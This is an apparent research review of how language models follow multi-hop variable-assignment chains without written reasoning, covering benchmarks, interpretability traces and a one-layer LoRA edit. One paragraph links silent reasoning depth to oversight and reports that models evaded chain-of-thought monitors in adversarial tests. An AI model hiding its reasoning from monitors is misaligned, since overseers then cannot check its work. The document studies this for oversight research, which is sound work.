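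Zhao and Du also use the theory to explain why training on written steps helps. Each written step has its own loss, so the model gets a training signal for each link even when the signal from the final answer is too weak to reach it. To check this in Pythia-160M, they compared the gradients at the correct source and at a distractor for chains of 10 to 50 links. The correct source's advantage shrank with length when the model had to find the root value, but persisted when it only had to find the parent. However, finding the parent takes a single hop at any length, so this result doesn't show that written steps preserve the signal along a long chain.

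### How far the two accounts fit together

Both accounts have three phases with a sudden change towards the end, but the phases are different. Wu and colleagues define theirs by test accuracy and the model's answers, while Zhao and Du define theirs by the direction of the gradient. The middle phase is a stable plateau of almost 13,000 steps in Wu and colleagues' account, but unstable by definition in Zhao and Du's. The step numbers are similar, around 14,000 to 34,000 for Wu and colleagues and 20,000 for Zhao and Du, but they aren't comparable because a training step covers 64 short programs in the first run and far more text in the second.

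Syntax is also an unlikely cause of the plateau in Wu and colleagues' run. The equals sign and the line break always occur in the same places, so the model should learn to predict them almost perfectly very early, after which they produce hardly any gradient. The line-1 constant could be the dominant token instead, since the softmax argument applies to any token that takes all the attention. But the shortcut runs through layer 1, and the heads that copy from line to line are in layers 6 to 9, so the shortcut doesn't have to block them. The theory also requires the dominant pattern to weaken before the model can learn links, but the line-1 shortcut stayed strong throughout.

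A plateau can arise without any dominant token. Guo and colleagues reduced their three-layer transformer to three numbers, α, β and γ, which set how strongly it performs each of the three steps needed to follow a two-hop chain. The attention weights for these steps are

$$w_1=\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N},\qquad w_2=\frac{e^{\beta w_1}}{e^{\beta w_1}+2N},\qquad w_3=\frac{e^{\gamma w_1w_2}}{e^{\gamma w_1w_2}+2N}$$

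where N stands for the number of competing tokens, all with a score of zero. All three numbers start at zero. If N is 20, w₁ starts at 1/21 and w₂ at 1/41, so the last step receives γ multiplied by 1/861, and changing γ has almost no effect until the first two steps work. When Guo and colleagues trained these three numbers by gradient descent, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly as all three rose together. This model contains no syntax and no shortcut. Its steps are simply useless without one another, and the same is true of the copying heads and the final lookup in Wu and colleagues' transformer.

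## How long a chain pretrained models can follow without writing out steps

The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained answers almost every four-hop question correctly. Most ordinary language models do badly at four hops when they have to answer directly, even though they are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Researchers have tested models with assignment programs, graphs, invented facts and nested function calls, each scored differently, and the same model can follow three steps in one test but only one in another.

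### Thirteen base models on the same programs

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest test on assignment chains, using thirteen base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The models come from four families and have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights. Each prompt introduces a short program, lists one assignment per line, and ends with a `print` statement and the word "Output:". Each program contains three chains of equal length, with capital letters as variables and nouns as root values.

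The score is choice accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the model gives the right root value a higher probability than the other two. Random guessing is right a third of the time. Jin and colleagues summarise each model by its reach, the longest chain it follows with at least 80% accuracy, interpolating between the lengths they tested. For example, Qwen3-8B scores 83.5% at three lines and 54% at four, so its reach is 3.1 lines. The line with the constant counts, so a reach of three lines means three hops.

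| Model | Layers | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines | 5 lines | Reach (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 52% | 34% | 35% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 76% | 40% | 35% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 77% | 51% | 36% | 34% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 98% | 83.5% | 54% | 41.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 94% | 94% | 69% | 48% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 50% | 41% | 29% | 30% | 1.4 |
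| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 78% | 47% | 28% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 95% | 69% | 38% | 41% | 2.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 85% | 54% | 36% | 37% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 98% | 94% | 62% | 39% | 3.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 96% | 69% | 46% | 3.6 |

The median reach is 2.2 lines. Every model scores at least 98% on a single line, so they can all handle the format, but at six lines all their scores are close to a third. Each score comes from 200 programs, so a difference of five or six points between two models means little.

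The 80% threshold is a convention, and a model that scores below it can still follow some chains. If a model guesses evenly whenever it fails to follow a chain, a score of 80% means that it followed 70% of the chains. Under the same assumption, Qwen3-8B follows about 30% of four-line chains.

Within a model family, larger models follow slightly longer chains. Qwen3-14B has more than twenty times as many weights as Qwen3-0.6B and follows about two more lines. Extra layers don't reliably help, since OLMo-3-32B has twice as many layers as OLMo-3-7B but follows chains of the same length. These models follow far fewer lines than their number of layers allows. Resolving one hop per layer would take a 32-layer model through about thirty lines, and pointer doubling would need only seven layers for that.

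Jin and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 292 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token. It reaches 4.0 lines. On 100 programs at each length, it scores 42% at six lines and 38% at eight, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. The model is about twenty times the size of Qwen3-14B but reaches less than half a line further.

### What a score of 50% can mean

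Choice accuracy ignores every word except the root values, so a model can get credit for a program even if its actual answer would be some other word. In some experiments, Jin and colleagues therefore use a stricter score, exact accuracy, which counts an answer only if the correct noun is the model's top prediction out of its whole vocabulary. This score has no fixed chance level, because a model that picked one of two root values at random would get 50%, while a model that answered with a variable name would get zero.

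Similar scores can mean different things because the score expected from guessing depends on the number of chains. On four-line chains, Qwen3-8B scores 54% by choice accuracy with three chains and 57.5% by exact accuracy with two. The 57.5% is weaker evidence that the model follows the chain, because it is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two root values, while 54% is far above the one-third expected with three.

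Exact accuracy on programs with two chains falls to 44.5% at eight lines and 15.5% at 24. At 24 lines, the model probably answers with neither chain's root value most of the time, since if it always chose one of the two, 15.5% would mean that it strongly preferred the wrong one. Exact accuracy at these lengths doesn't distinguish between losing track of the chain and not answering with a noun.

Solved examples in the prompt can help show whether a model fails because it doesn't know what an answer should look like or because it can't follow the chain. Jin and colleagues gave four solved examples to Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model, and its exact accuracy on one-line chains rose from 3% to 100%. However, the length of chain it could follow stayed at 3.3 lines or less. The examples taught the model the form of the answer but not how to follow a longer chain.

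Accuracy also depends on how the assignments are worded. On five-line chains, exact accuracy without any adaptation was 41% for JavaScript assignments such as `const B = A;` and 0% for English sentences of the form "B means the same as A." Random guessing among the root values would score above 0%, so the English result probably reflects the kind of word the model predicted next more than its ability to follow the chain.

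### Graphs and invented facts

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models of 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights with written reasoning switched off. In one half of the study, the prompt lists the edges of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes, and the model has to name a node exactly k hops from a given start. Three of the models, from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, named a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 9–40% at two hops and was 12–24% at three. The other twelve models showed the same pattern.

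This task differs from following assignments in a program, so the apparent collapse after one hop isn't directly comparable with the much better results there. In a program, each variable has a single parent, so the model has only one path to follow. In these graphs, a node has three neighbours on average, and "exactly two hops" excludes any node that is also a direct neighbour. The model has to follow several branches and then check its result against the start node's list of neighbours.

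Random guessing also does fairly well at longer distances. By a rough count, one node in seven is exactly two hops from the start and one in four is exactly three hops away. The 12–24% at three hops is therefore no better than random guessing, while the best result at two hops, 40%, is clearly better.

The other half of *ImplicitHop* is much closer to an assignment chain. Detkov and colleagues took real facts from Wikidata, such as who directed a film and when that person was born, and joined as many as six of them into a chain. They gave every person and thing an invented name so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains that use the same relations. The same three models answered at least 94% of questions correctly up to three hops. Kimi then fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek was at chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

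By the 80% criterion, Kimi can follow about four hops on these facts, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash on assignment programs. The match may be a coincidence, because the two tasks differ in several ways. A question about facts is probably easier in that it names each relation, as in "the birth year of the director of", so the model can tell what kind of fact to look for at each hop and when to stop, while the lines of an assignment program all look alike. But the fact questions are probably harder in that they have sixteen decoys, compared with two distractor chains in the programs.

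The same chains were much harder when the model had to recall the facts. Detkov and colleagues kept only chains whose individual facts a model could state correctly, and asked the question with no facts in the prompt. At two hops, accuracy was 37–64%, compared with 100% when the prompt contained the facts under invented names. At four or more hops, it was at most 12%. Tests of memorised facts therefore measure recall as well as the ability to follow references, so a model's score on them doesn't show how long a chain it can follow in a program.

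Models of a size that handles two-line programs can also do poorly on a simple two-hop question. In *Physics of Language Models*, 8-billion-weight transformers scored about 50% on a question that links one person's birth year to another's, where guessing is right a third of the time. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the question. Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size, scores 81% on two-line programs with the same chance level.

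The training data may account for part of the gap. The models in *Physics of Language Models* learned from a trillion tokens of web text, about a fifteenth as much as Llama-3.1-8B. Allen-Zhu, who ran the study, recommends adding short reasoning examples to the training data early rather than in later stages. But the two tests also differ in wording, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the data matters.

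### Nested function calls

A program can also chain its steps through functions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, gave models a list of one-line Python functions such as these:

```
def oak(x): return x + 2
def elm(x): return oak(x) + 1
```

The question asks for the value of a call, here `elm(4)`, which is 7. Comments pad every list to 26 lines, so longer chains don't make the prompt longer. The prompt begins with four worked examples. The model may write at most eight tokens, and only the first number counts, so it can't write out the steps.

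The test covered eleven instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was 88–100% with a single function, at most 52% with four nested functions, and at most 15% with eight. Qwen2.5-32B was at least 80% accurate with up to three functions, three other models with up to two, and the remaining seven with only one.

Qwen3-8B was among those seven, although its base version follows three lines of assignments. Function calls require more, because each level adds a number to the result. Finding the chain seems to have been only part of the difficulty. When the prompt also spelled out which function calls which, in order, average accuracy changed by at most nine points. The model still had to look up every constant and add them all, and it mostly failed. The limit of one to three levels is therefore for following references and adding numbers combined, and it probably understates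 how far the same models can follow references alone.

### A frontier model that follows ten hops

All of these tests use models with open weights, which researchers can run and inspect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers the strongest closed models. It reports the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of problems, answered without written reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written steps). On one set, an n-hop lookup with 1,000 questions, Astra answered every question correctly, including those with ten hops, while the earlier GPT-5.5 got 63%.

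Astra followed ten hops without a mistake, well beyond anything in the open-model tests, so a short reach isn't a general property of large language models. The result doesn't establish how long a chain Astra could follow in assignment programs, though. The post doesn't describe how the lookups are written or how many distractors they contain, and the invented facts in *ImplicitHop* show how much such details can matter. Because Astra got everything right, the test also doesn't show where it would start to fail. A fair comparison would test Astra on the three-chain programs with ten or more lines.

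Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out steps is uneven. When it had to answer immediately, it solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are also number grids.

The same post tested whether adding text with no information about the problem helps, by appending the numbers from 1 up to 1,000 to the question. On competition mathematics, 500 such tokens raised accuracy by about twelve percentage points from a baseline of 77%. Extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but each position still passes through the same layers, so they can't lengthen the longest sequence of dependent steps. They are more likely to help with problems that split into separate parts than with a single long chain. The lookup questions couldn't show whether the extra tokens helped, because Astra already had a perfect score.

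### What changes when the model writes the steps

A model that can write out steps before it answers doesn't need to follow a long chain in a single pass through its layers. Each token it writes takes a new pass, and later passes can read that token. To find c in the chain a=3, b=a, c=b, for example, the model can first write that b is 3, and then it needs only one more lookup. As the chain grows, the model uses more passes, but each pass still follows only one or two hops.

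*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* shows when variables' values appear inside the model. Each problem gives a few equations, such as A=3+B, B=1+C, C=2+2, then asks about A. The model restates the equations, solves C, substitutes the result into the equation for B, and so on. The researchers trained a linear probe at every token position and layer to read each variable's value, then looked for the earliest position where a probe was more than 90% accurate.

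In Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy for each variable crossed the threshold at the written equation that states its value, first for C, then B, then A. Before the model wrote anything, the best probes read C correctly 50.6% of the time, B 22.6% and A 18.1%. Even the figure for C does not necessarily mean that the model had already calculated it. Nine models from several families behaved similarly on a problem with two calculations.

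Activation patching also supports the account that the model uses the intermediate results it has written out. The researchers replaced the model's internal states, one equation and four layers at a time, with states from another problem. Replacing states in the written steps changed the final answer, while replacing states in the original problem had little effect. Each new result depended mainly on the equation the model was writing and on the most recent place where the text stated a value it needed.

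Unlike assignment chains, these problems require an addition for almost every value. The exception, a variable set directly to a number, was readable as soon as it appeared. A chain of plain copies needs no arithmetic, so a model may well resolve its first two or three lines before it writes anything, which is consistent with the reach figures.

Writing out steps replaces one hard question with many easy ones, but even a small error rate per step makes long chains fail often. If a model gets each hop right 99% of the time, it completes a 24-hop chain 79% of the time. At 98% per hop, that falls to 62%.

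Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, splitting the nested function calls into separate prompts, one level at a time, and inserting each result into the next prompt. At eight levels, this raised the accuracy of eight models from 1–15% to 43–99%. Mistral-Small-24B still reached 70% at 24 levels, which corresponds to about 98.5% per step.

The three OLMo-2 models in that test were still only 4–6% accurate on eight levels with the split. They were right at least 88% of the time on a single function, so compounding errors alone would have left about a third of the chains correct. The later prompts contain a line that an earlier result has replaced, which may have caused the additional errors. Splitting means the model doesn't have to follow a long chain all at once, but it still has to handle the format of each smaller question.

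Asking for two or three levels per prompt, the most a model could follow at least 80% of the time, took fewer prompts but was less accurate. At eight levels, the four models that could follow more than one level per prompt scored 24–51%, compared with 43–99% when asked for one level at a time. Each prompt should therefore ask for a step well within the model's ability, since a step at its limit fails up to a fifth of the time.

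How long a chain a model can follow silently also matters to people who oversee AI systems by reading the reasoning they write. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* calls written reasoning a valuable tool for oversight and proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without it. If a model can follow only three hops silently, any longer sequence of dependent steps has to pass through text that a person can check. A model that follows ten hops can leave more of its reasoning unwritten, although looking up references in a prompt is much simpler than planning. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could get past its monitors of written reasoning in adversarial tests, most of which instructed the models to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.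 *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Astra is a looped model, and several safety experts told Fortune, for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

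## What happens inside a pretrained model that follows a chain

Qwen3-8B reliably follows only about three lines of a chain, although it has 36 layers. To find out what the layers do, researchers have patched and ablated pretrained models while the models answer. Several of these studies cover only a single lookup, in which the model retrieves one variable's value, but Jin and colleagues traced whole chains.

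### Looking up one variable

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, searched LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer model, for the parts that fetch a variable's value. Their prompts assign two-digit numbers to x and another variable, then ask for the sum or difference. The right parts had to pass two tests. When their outputs are replaced with those from a prompt with a different value of x, the model should give that other prompt's answer. When the replacements come from a prompt that subtracts instead of adding, the answer should stay the same, because fetching x doesn't depend on the operation.

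An optimiser then searched all 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward networks for a small set that passes both tests. It chose nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and one feed-forward network in layer 27. Swapping their outputs changed the answer as intended in 84% of test cases and preserved it as intended in 82%. The set also worked on multiplication (84% and 91%), which the search had never used. Without the second test, the search picked ten feed-forward networks, almost all from layer 27 onward. These probably write the finished result and do little to fetch x.

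Davies and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer and swapped only what each part adds at the final token. Their result therefore shows how a value gets to where the model needs it, but not how the model linked that value to the name x.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found both steps in a model they trained on Python code. They forced most of its weights to zero, so each neuron has few connections and the model's computation is easier to trace. In one task, the model must predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows the variable `current`, depending on whether an earlier line was `current = set()` or `current = ""`. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token that holds the value. A head in layer 6 then matches the name at the end of the text with this copy and moves the value's type to the end of the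 text.

This is the two-layer lookup that induction heads perform. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so they remain small. An ordinary model may spread the same lookup over many more heads.

Zhao and Du tested ordinary models on real code. They hid one use of a variable, as in `return a + <VAR>`, and asked the model for the missing name. For each head, they measured how much attention goes from a variable's use to its definition, then switched off the eight heads where this was highest. For comparison, they switched off eight random heads instead.

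| Model and language | Unmodified | Without 8 binding heads | Without 8 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

Removing the binding heads lowered the score by only three to four points more than removing random heads in all four cases. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still scores above 0.82 without these heads, so either other heads can do the same job or the surrounding code often reveals the right name. The task also isn't multi-hop, since the model only has to pick the right name, without tracing it to a constant.

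Zhao and Du checked their heads by ablation, which helps because attention alone can mislead. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a search for binding heads in small language models, using sentences that say which city a person lives in. Pythia performed better without the heads that were picked out by their attention to the correct city. Those heads mostly attend to the first token of the text. Excluding all heads that mostly attend to the first token would not solve the problem, because in OLMo such heads perform the task.

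### Where the root value and the pointers go in Qwen3-8B

Jin and colleagues traced chains in Qwen3-8B by changing one thing in a program and then undoing the change inside the model. They either replaced the noun at the start of a chain or redirected one pointer, the variable on the right-hand side of a line, to another chain. They then ran the changed program, restored the original vector at a single position p and layer ℓ, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

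$$S(p,\ell)=\frac{g(\text{changed, with original vector at }p,\ell)-g(\text{changed})}{g(\text{original})-g(\text{changed})}$$

Here g is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the changed program's answer. S is 0 if restoring the vector leaves g unchanged and 1 if it returns g to its value on the original program.

When the noun was replaced, restoring it at its own position recovered the correct answer through most of the network. The final token holds half of the effect only near layer 32 of 36, and this layer hardly changes between chains of one line and four. Similarly, in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, the correct noun first becomes the top candidate in at least half of the programs after 23 layers for every chain length from one to four lines. If these models copied the noun from line to line, longer chains should need more layers.

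Pointers reach the final token much earlier. In five-line chains that Qwen3-8B answers correctly, the pointer nearest the question arrives first, followed by the one before it. In three-line programs, a pointer's own position loses half its effect at layer 20.5 on average, and the transfer is largely complete by layer 24.

To confirm the timing, Jin and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to the lines that hold pointers. They left the root lines visible, so the answer was still available. The results below are for programs with three two-line chains each.

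| Model | No blocking | Blocked while pointers are being read | Blocked from then until the value is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 93% | 40% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 53% | 85% |

Blocking does little harm after the pointers have arrived. The final token could take more hops in the several layers that remain before the model copies the noun, but it doesn't. Qwen3-8B keeps 76% accuracy in the middle column partly because the final token begins attending to pointers a few layers before their effects start to move.

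### The relay stops at line four

The model resolves part of the chain at the program lines, before the final token attends to them. Jin and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which chain a line belongs to from the vector at the line's pointer. They used programs with two chains and counted a line as resolved if the probe was at least 75% accurate. Line two is resolved from the start, since it names the root variable directly. Line three is resolved from layer 9 and line four from layer 17, but no line after that is resolved at any layer. Across the thirteen base models, the last resolved line ranges from three to five, and only Qwen3-14B reaches line five.

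Together, these measurements suggest how Qwen3-8B answers a five-line program such as `A = apple`, `B = A`, `C = B`, `D = C`, `E = D`, `print(E)`:

| Layers | What happens |
|---|---|
| up to 9 | line three (`C = B`) picks up which chain it belongs to |
| up to 17 | line four (`D = C`) does too |
| about 13 to 22 | the final token reads the pointer D on line five, then finds line four |
| about 24 to 31 | the final token follows no more pointers |
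| around 32 | the final token copies `apple` from line one |

The final token doesn't have to follow the whole chain, because line four already contains information identifying the chain it belongs to. The token can reach a resolved line in one or two steps, and a late layer completes the remaining computation.

This account describes successful answers, which are only slightly more common than chance on five-line programs. The 75% accuracy threshold for a resolved line helps explain the low success rate. A probe guessing between two chains is right half the time, so 75% accuracy could mean that line four carries a usable mark in only about half of the programs. The final token then has to read that mark correctly, and each further step can fail.

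The evidence for the relay in the unmodified model is also less direct than the evidence for the final token's reading, because it comes mainly from probes, but the patching results support it. When the model answers a five-line problem correctly, the final token resolves only the last one or two pointers, so the model must have resolved the earlier ones at the lines themselves.

The relay is slow, with eight layers between lines three and four. Each line attends more to its parent than to the corresponding line of the other chain, but there is no such difference for lines further up. The vectors also contain little information about distant names. Probes for variables defined more than two lines up the chain are never more than 19% accurate, compared with 3% by chance. Qwen3-8B therefore doesn't seem to use pointer doubling, which would require lines to read from further and further away.

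It is less clear why the relay stops. Heads that read from a line's parent also exist in layers 18 to 22, after line four is resolved, so line five could in principle use them. A small trained edit at layer 14 gets existing heads to carry the relay much further, so the weights for more steps are already there. One possible explanation is that the mark weakens with each line until the next line can't use it, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this.

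### Passing on a chain's identity instead of its value

Like Qwen3-8B, the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch resolves lines before it reads the question, but its lines pass on the value itself, while those in Qwen3-8B pass on only which chain they belong to. Replacing the root value therefore revealed most of the mechanism in the small model, but in Qwen3-8B it makes the lines between the noun and the final token appear to do nothing.

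Training may explain the difference. The small model was trained only on these programs, with ten possible constants, so carrying a digit along the chain was easy to learn. Qwen3-8B learned from ordinary text, in which a name can refer to almost anything. A mark showing where to look works for any content, and the model needs a mechanism for copying earlier words anyway. No experiment has compared the two explanations, for example by training the small model with thousands of different constants.

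In a task without programs, Gemma2-9B also leaves the content in place and works out where to find it. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave it sentences that put a rabbit in box R and a sock in box S, then swapped the contents and asked what box R contains. Patching suggests that the model leaves the sock recorded where the text first mentions it, rather than updating both boxes when it reads about the swap. When asked, it works out that R now refers to S and then retrieves the sock.

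With only 38 of its 672 heads, the model reached 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. In one group of these heads, Oh and Demberg replaced only the attention pattern with the pattern from a prompt whose answer was in a different position. This raised the score of the object at that position in the original prompt by 6.79, but the score of a new object from the other prompt by only 0.26. These heads therefore select a location and don't carry the object itself.

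### Why extra layers add no hops

Jin and colleagues found that the whole period of pointer reading in pretrained models has a roughly fixed length. This doesn't fit well with each hop taking a fixed share of the network, which would give a deeper model more layers for each hop but no more hops, or with each hop taking a fixed number of layers, which would let a deeper model follow more hops.

Across models with 16 to 64 layers, a pointer's effect at its own position took an average of 7.1 layers to fall from 90% to 10%, with individual models ranging from 5.4 to 10.2. This number didn't grow with the model's depth. Pointer reading starts about 42% of the way through the network, so a deeper model starts reading later, reads for about as many layers, and has more layers left afterward.

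| Model | Layers | Pointer reading half over at layer | Value copied around layer | Last line resolved by the relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 15 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 20.5 | 32 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 30 | 54 | 4 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 19 | 42 | 4 |

OLMo-3-32B reaches the midpoint of pointer reading only four layers later than OLMo-3-7B, and copies the value 23 layers after that. Larger models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families resolve more pointers than smaller ones, but within a similar number of layers, so they seem to get better at each step.

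The widths for individual models are rough. Using two chains instead of three changed some of them by up to four layers, and the widths increased slightly with depth under two of the nine threshold settings. The average is more reliable, and it is far from what we would expect if the reading period grew in proportion to depth.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar pattern on other tasks, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time for all tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had a considerable effect, but skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. The later layers still adjusted the next-word probabilities at the token where they ran.

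This fits the relay in Qwen3-8B, where line four is resolved at layer 17 of 36 and later layers add nothing for other lines to use. It is also compatible with the late copy. The final token reads the noun at layer 32, but the noun has been at its own position since the start, so the copy doesn't depend on anything later layers add there.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether questions that need more hops between facts use later layers. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the number of hops, and they found no evidence that the model builds later steps on earlier ones. This seems to conflict with the pointer traces, in which the nearest pointer arrives first, but the score averages over all 80 layers and was calculated from only 20 questions per number of hops. If all the hops happen within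 about seven layers, an extra hop would barely change the average. The questions also draw on memorised facts, whereas an assignment program gives all the links in the prompt.

Another of their results fits less well. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors in Qwen2.5-14B from those in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. Pointer reading doesn't spread out like this, although the layer where it starts depends on the model's depth. Both can be true, since the maps compare everything in the vectors and pointer reading is probably a small part of that.

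The training objective is one possible cause of the unused layers. A language model learns to predict the next token at every position, so the later layers at a program line mostly help predict the token that comes next there. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on mathematics problems from scratch. Models that didn't have to predict the text of the question used more of their layers on the answer. A looped model did so even when it also had to predict the question. All of these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, which ordinary pretrained models mostly didn't. So an ordinary transformer can learn to spread a calculation over its layers, but pretraining on general text doesn't seem to teach it to. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from small models and four example problems.

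Later training doesn't seem to change this much. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and reports unused depth at every scale, on both easy and hard tasks.

### A test with two hops in English

Guo and colleagues gave Llama2-7B short English statements with invented names, for example that a species belongs to a genus and the genus to a family, and asked for the family of the species. With one chain in the prompt, the model answered well. Adding one distractor chain halved the probability of the correct answer. With more distractors, the model gave the correct family about the same probability as any of the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues concluded that the model guesses among the ends of the chains, as their three-layer transformer did early in training.

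They inferred this from the answers and didn't trace the layers of Llama2-7B. A model that followed the first hop but lost the second would produce the same probabilities. The other models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also failed with distractors. But Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers most two-line programs in Jin and colleagues' test, even though each has two distractor chains, so it doesn't guess whenever there are distractors.

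The order of the statements could explain some of the difference. As in Guo and colleagues' synthetic data, the first hop always comes before the second, so a relay like the one in Qwen3-8B would help little. The English wording and invented names may also make the task harder. Testing the same statements in both orders would separate these explanations.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain, and it then answered correctly on prompts with up to five chains. They interpret this as the model switching to following the chain from the final token, one hop at a time. If so, its 32 layers were already enough to fit the second hop before fine-tuning.

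### Variables that change their value

Programs often assign the same variable twice. After `a = 3`, `b = a` and `a = 5`, for example, the value of b is still 3. A model that resolves `b = a` as it reads that line can't use the later value by mistake, because it can't attend to later lines. A model that waits for the question has to work out which assignment came first. Tang and colleagues showed how this can fail, using English sentences about objects in boxes. When a sentence removes an object, the models they studied mark the object itself as removed, regardless of the box. The mark can persist after a later sentence puts the object into another box. In those cases, CodeLlama-13B left the object out of its answer 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1% of the time. When a sentence removed a hat from a box that had never held it, however, Llama-3.1-70B left the hat out of its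 real box in 49% of cases, and CodeLlama-13B in 84%. Erasing the mark inside the model restored many of the missing objects, but worked less well for objects that had been removed and put back, where the model also has to get the order of events right. Tang and colleagues didn't test programs, but Qwen3-8B could have the same problem if it had to choose between two assignments to one variable at the final token.

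## Longer chains from a small edit or from repeated layers

In Qwen3-8B, the relay stops at line four, although later layers contain heads that could carry it further. Jin and colleagues extended it past line four by training 65,537 new parameters and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They then did the same in looped models, which run a block of layers several times, so the relay has more layers to advance through.

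### A LoRA at one layer

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to adapt a large model by training few parameters. It freezes the model's weights and trains a correction to them. A full correction to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would have almost 17 million entries. LoRA builds the correction as a product BA, where A has a few rows and B has the same number of columns. That number is called the rank. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries.

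Most LoRAs correct the matrices inside attention heads and feed-forward networks. Jin and colleagues apply theirs to the residual stream, at the input of a single layer:

$$h\leftarrow s\,h+BA\,h$$

Here h is the vector at one token position and s is a single trained number. A computes eight weighted sums of the entries of h, and B turns them into a change to the whole vector. In Qwen3-8B, the edit has 65,537 parameters in total. Training left s at 1.0006, so almost all of the effect comes from BA. The edit treats each position separately, so only the frozen attention heads can carry information from one program line to another.

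In Qwen3-8B, the edit sits at the input of layer 14 (counting from zero). Training took 1,200 steps of 16 programs each, with two chains of up to 20 lines per program. The loss penalized both errors in the answer and changes to the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. Perplexity on such text, where lower is better, rose from 10.14 to 10.148. Jin and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour in general.

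The table gives exact accuracy, which requires the correct noun to be the model's top prediction, before and after the edit.

| Program | 8 lines | 16 lines | 24 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains, level order | 44.5% → 100% | 15.5% → 98.5% | 15.5% → 99% |
| Two chains, interleaved | 44% → 95% | 21.5% → 82% | 17% → 76.5% |
| Three chains, level order | 15.5% → 83.5% | 8% → 58% | not tested |

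In level order, the program lists the first line of every chain, then the second line of every chain, and so on. With two chains, a line's parent is at most three lines above it. Interleaved programs merge the chains at random, so the parent can be much further away. The edit was trained only on two chains in level order, which partly explains the lower scores in the other two rows. A second edit, trained for 2,000 steps on chains of up to 40 lines, scored 98% at 40 lines and 88% at 48, and had a reach of 50 lines.

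Roughly half of the gain comes from giving the right kind of answer rather than from following the chain. When Jin and colleagues put the same kind of edit at layer 26, the model scored 54.5% on 24-line programs, compared with 17.5% unedited and 96.5% with the edit at layer 14. With the edit at layer 26, the model learned to answer with one of the two root values but chose between them almost at random.

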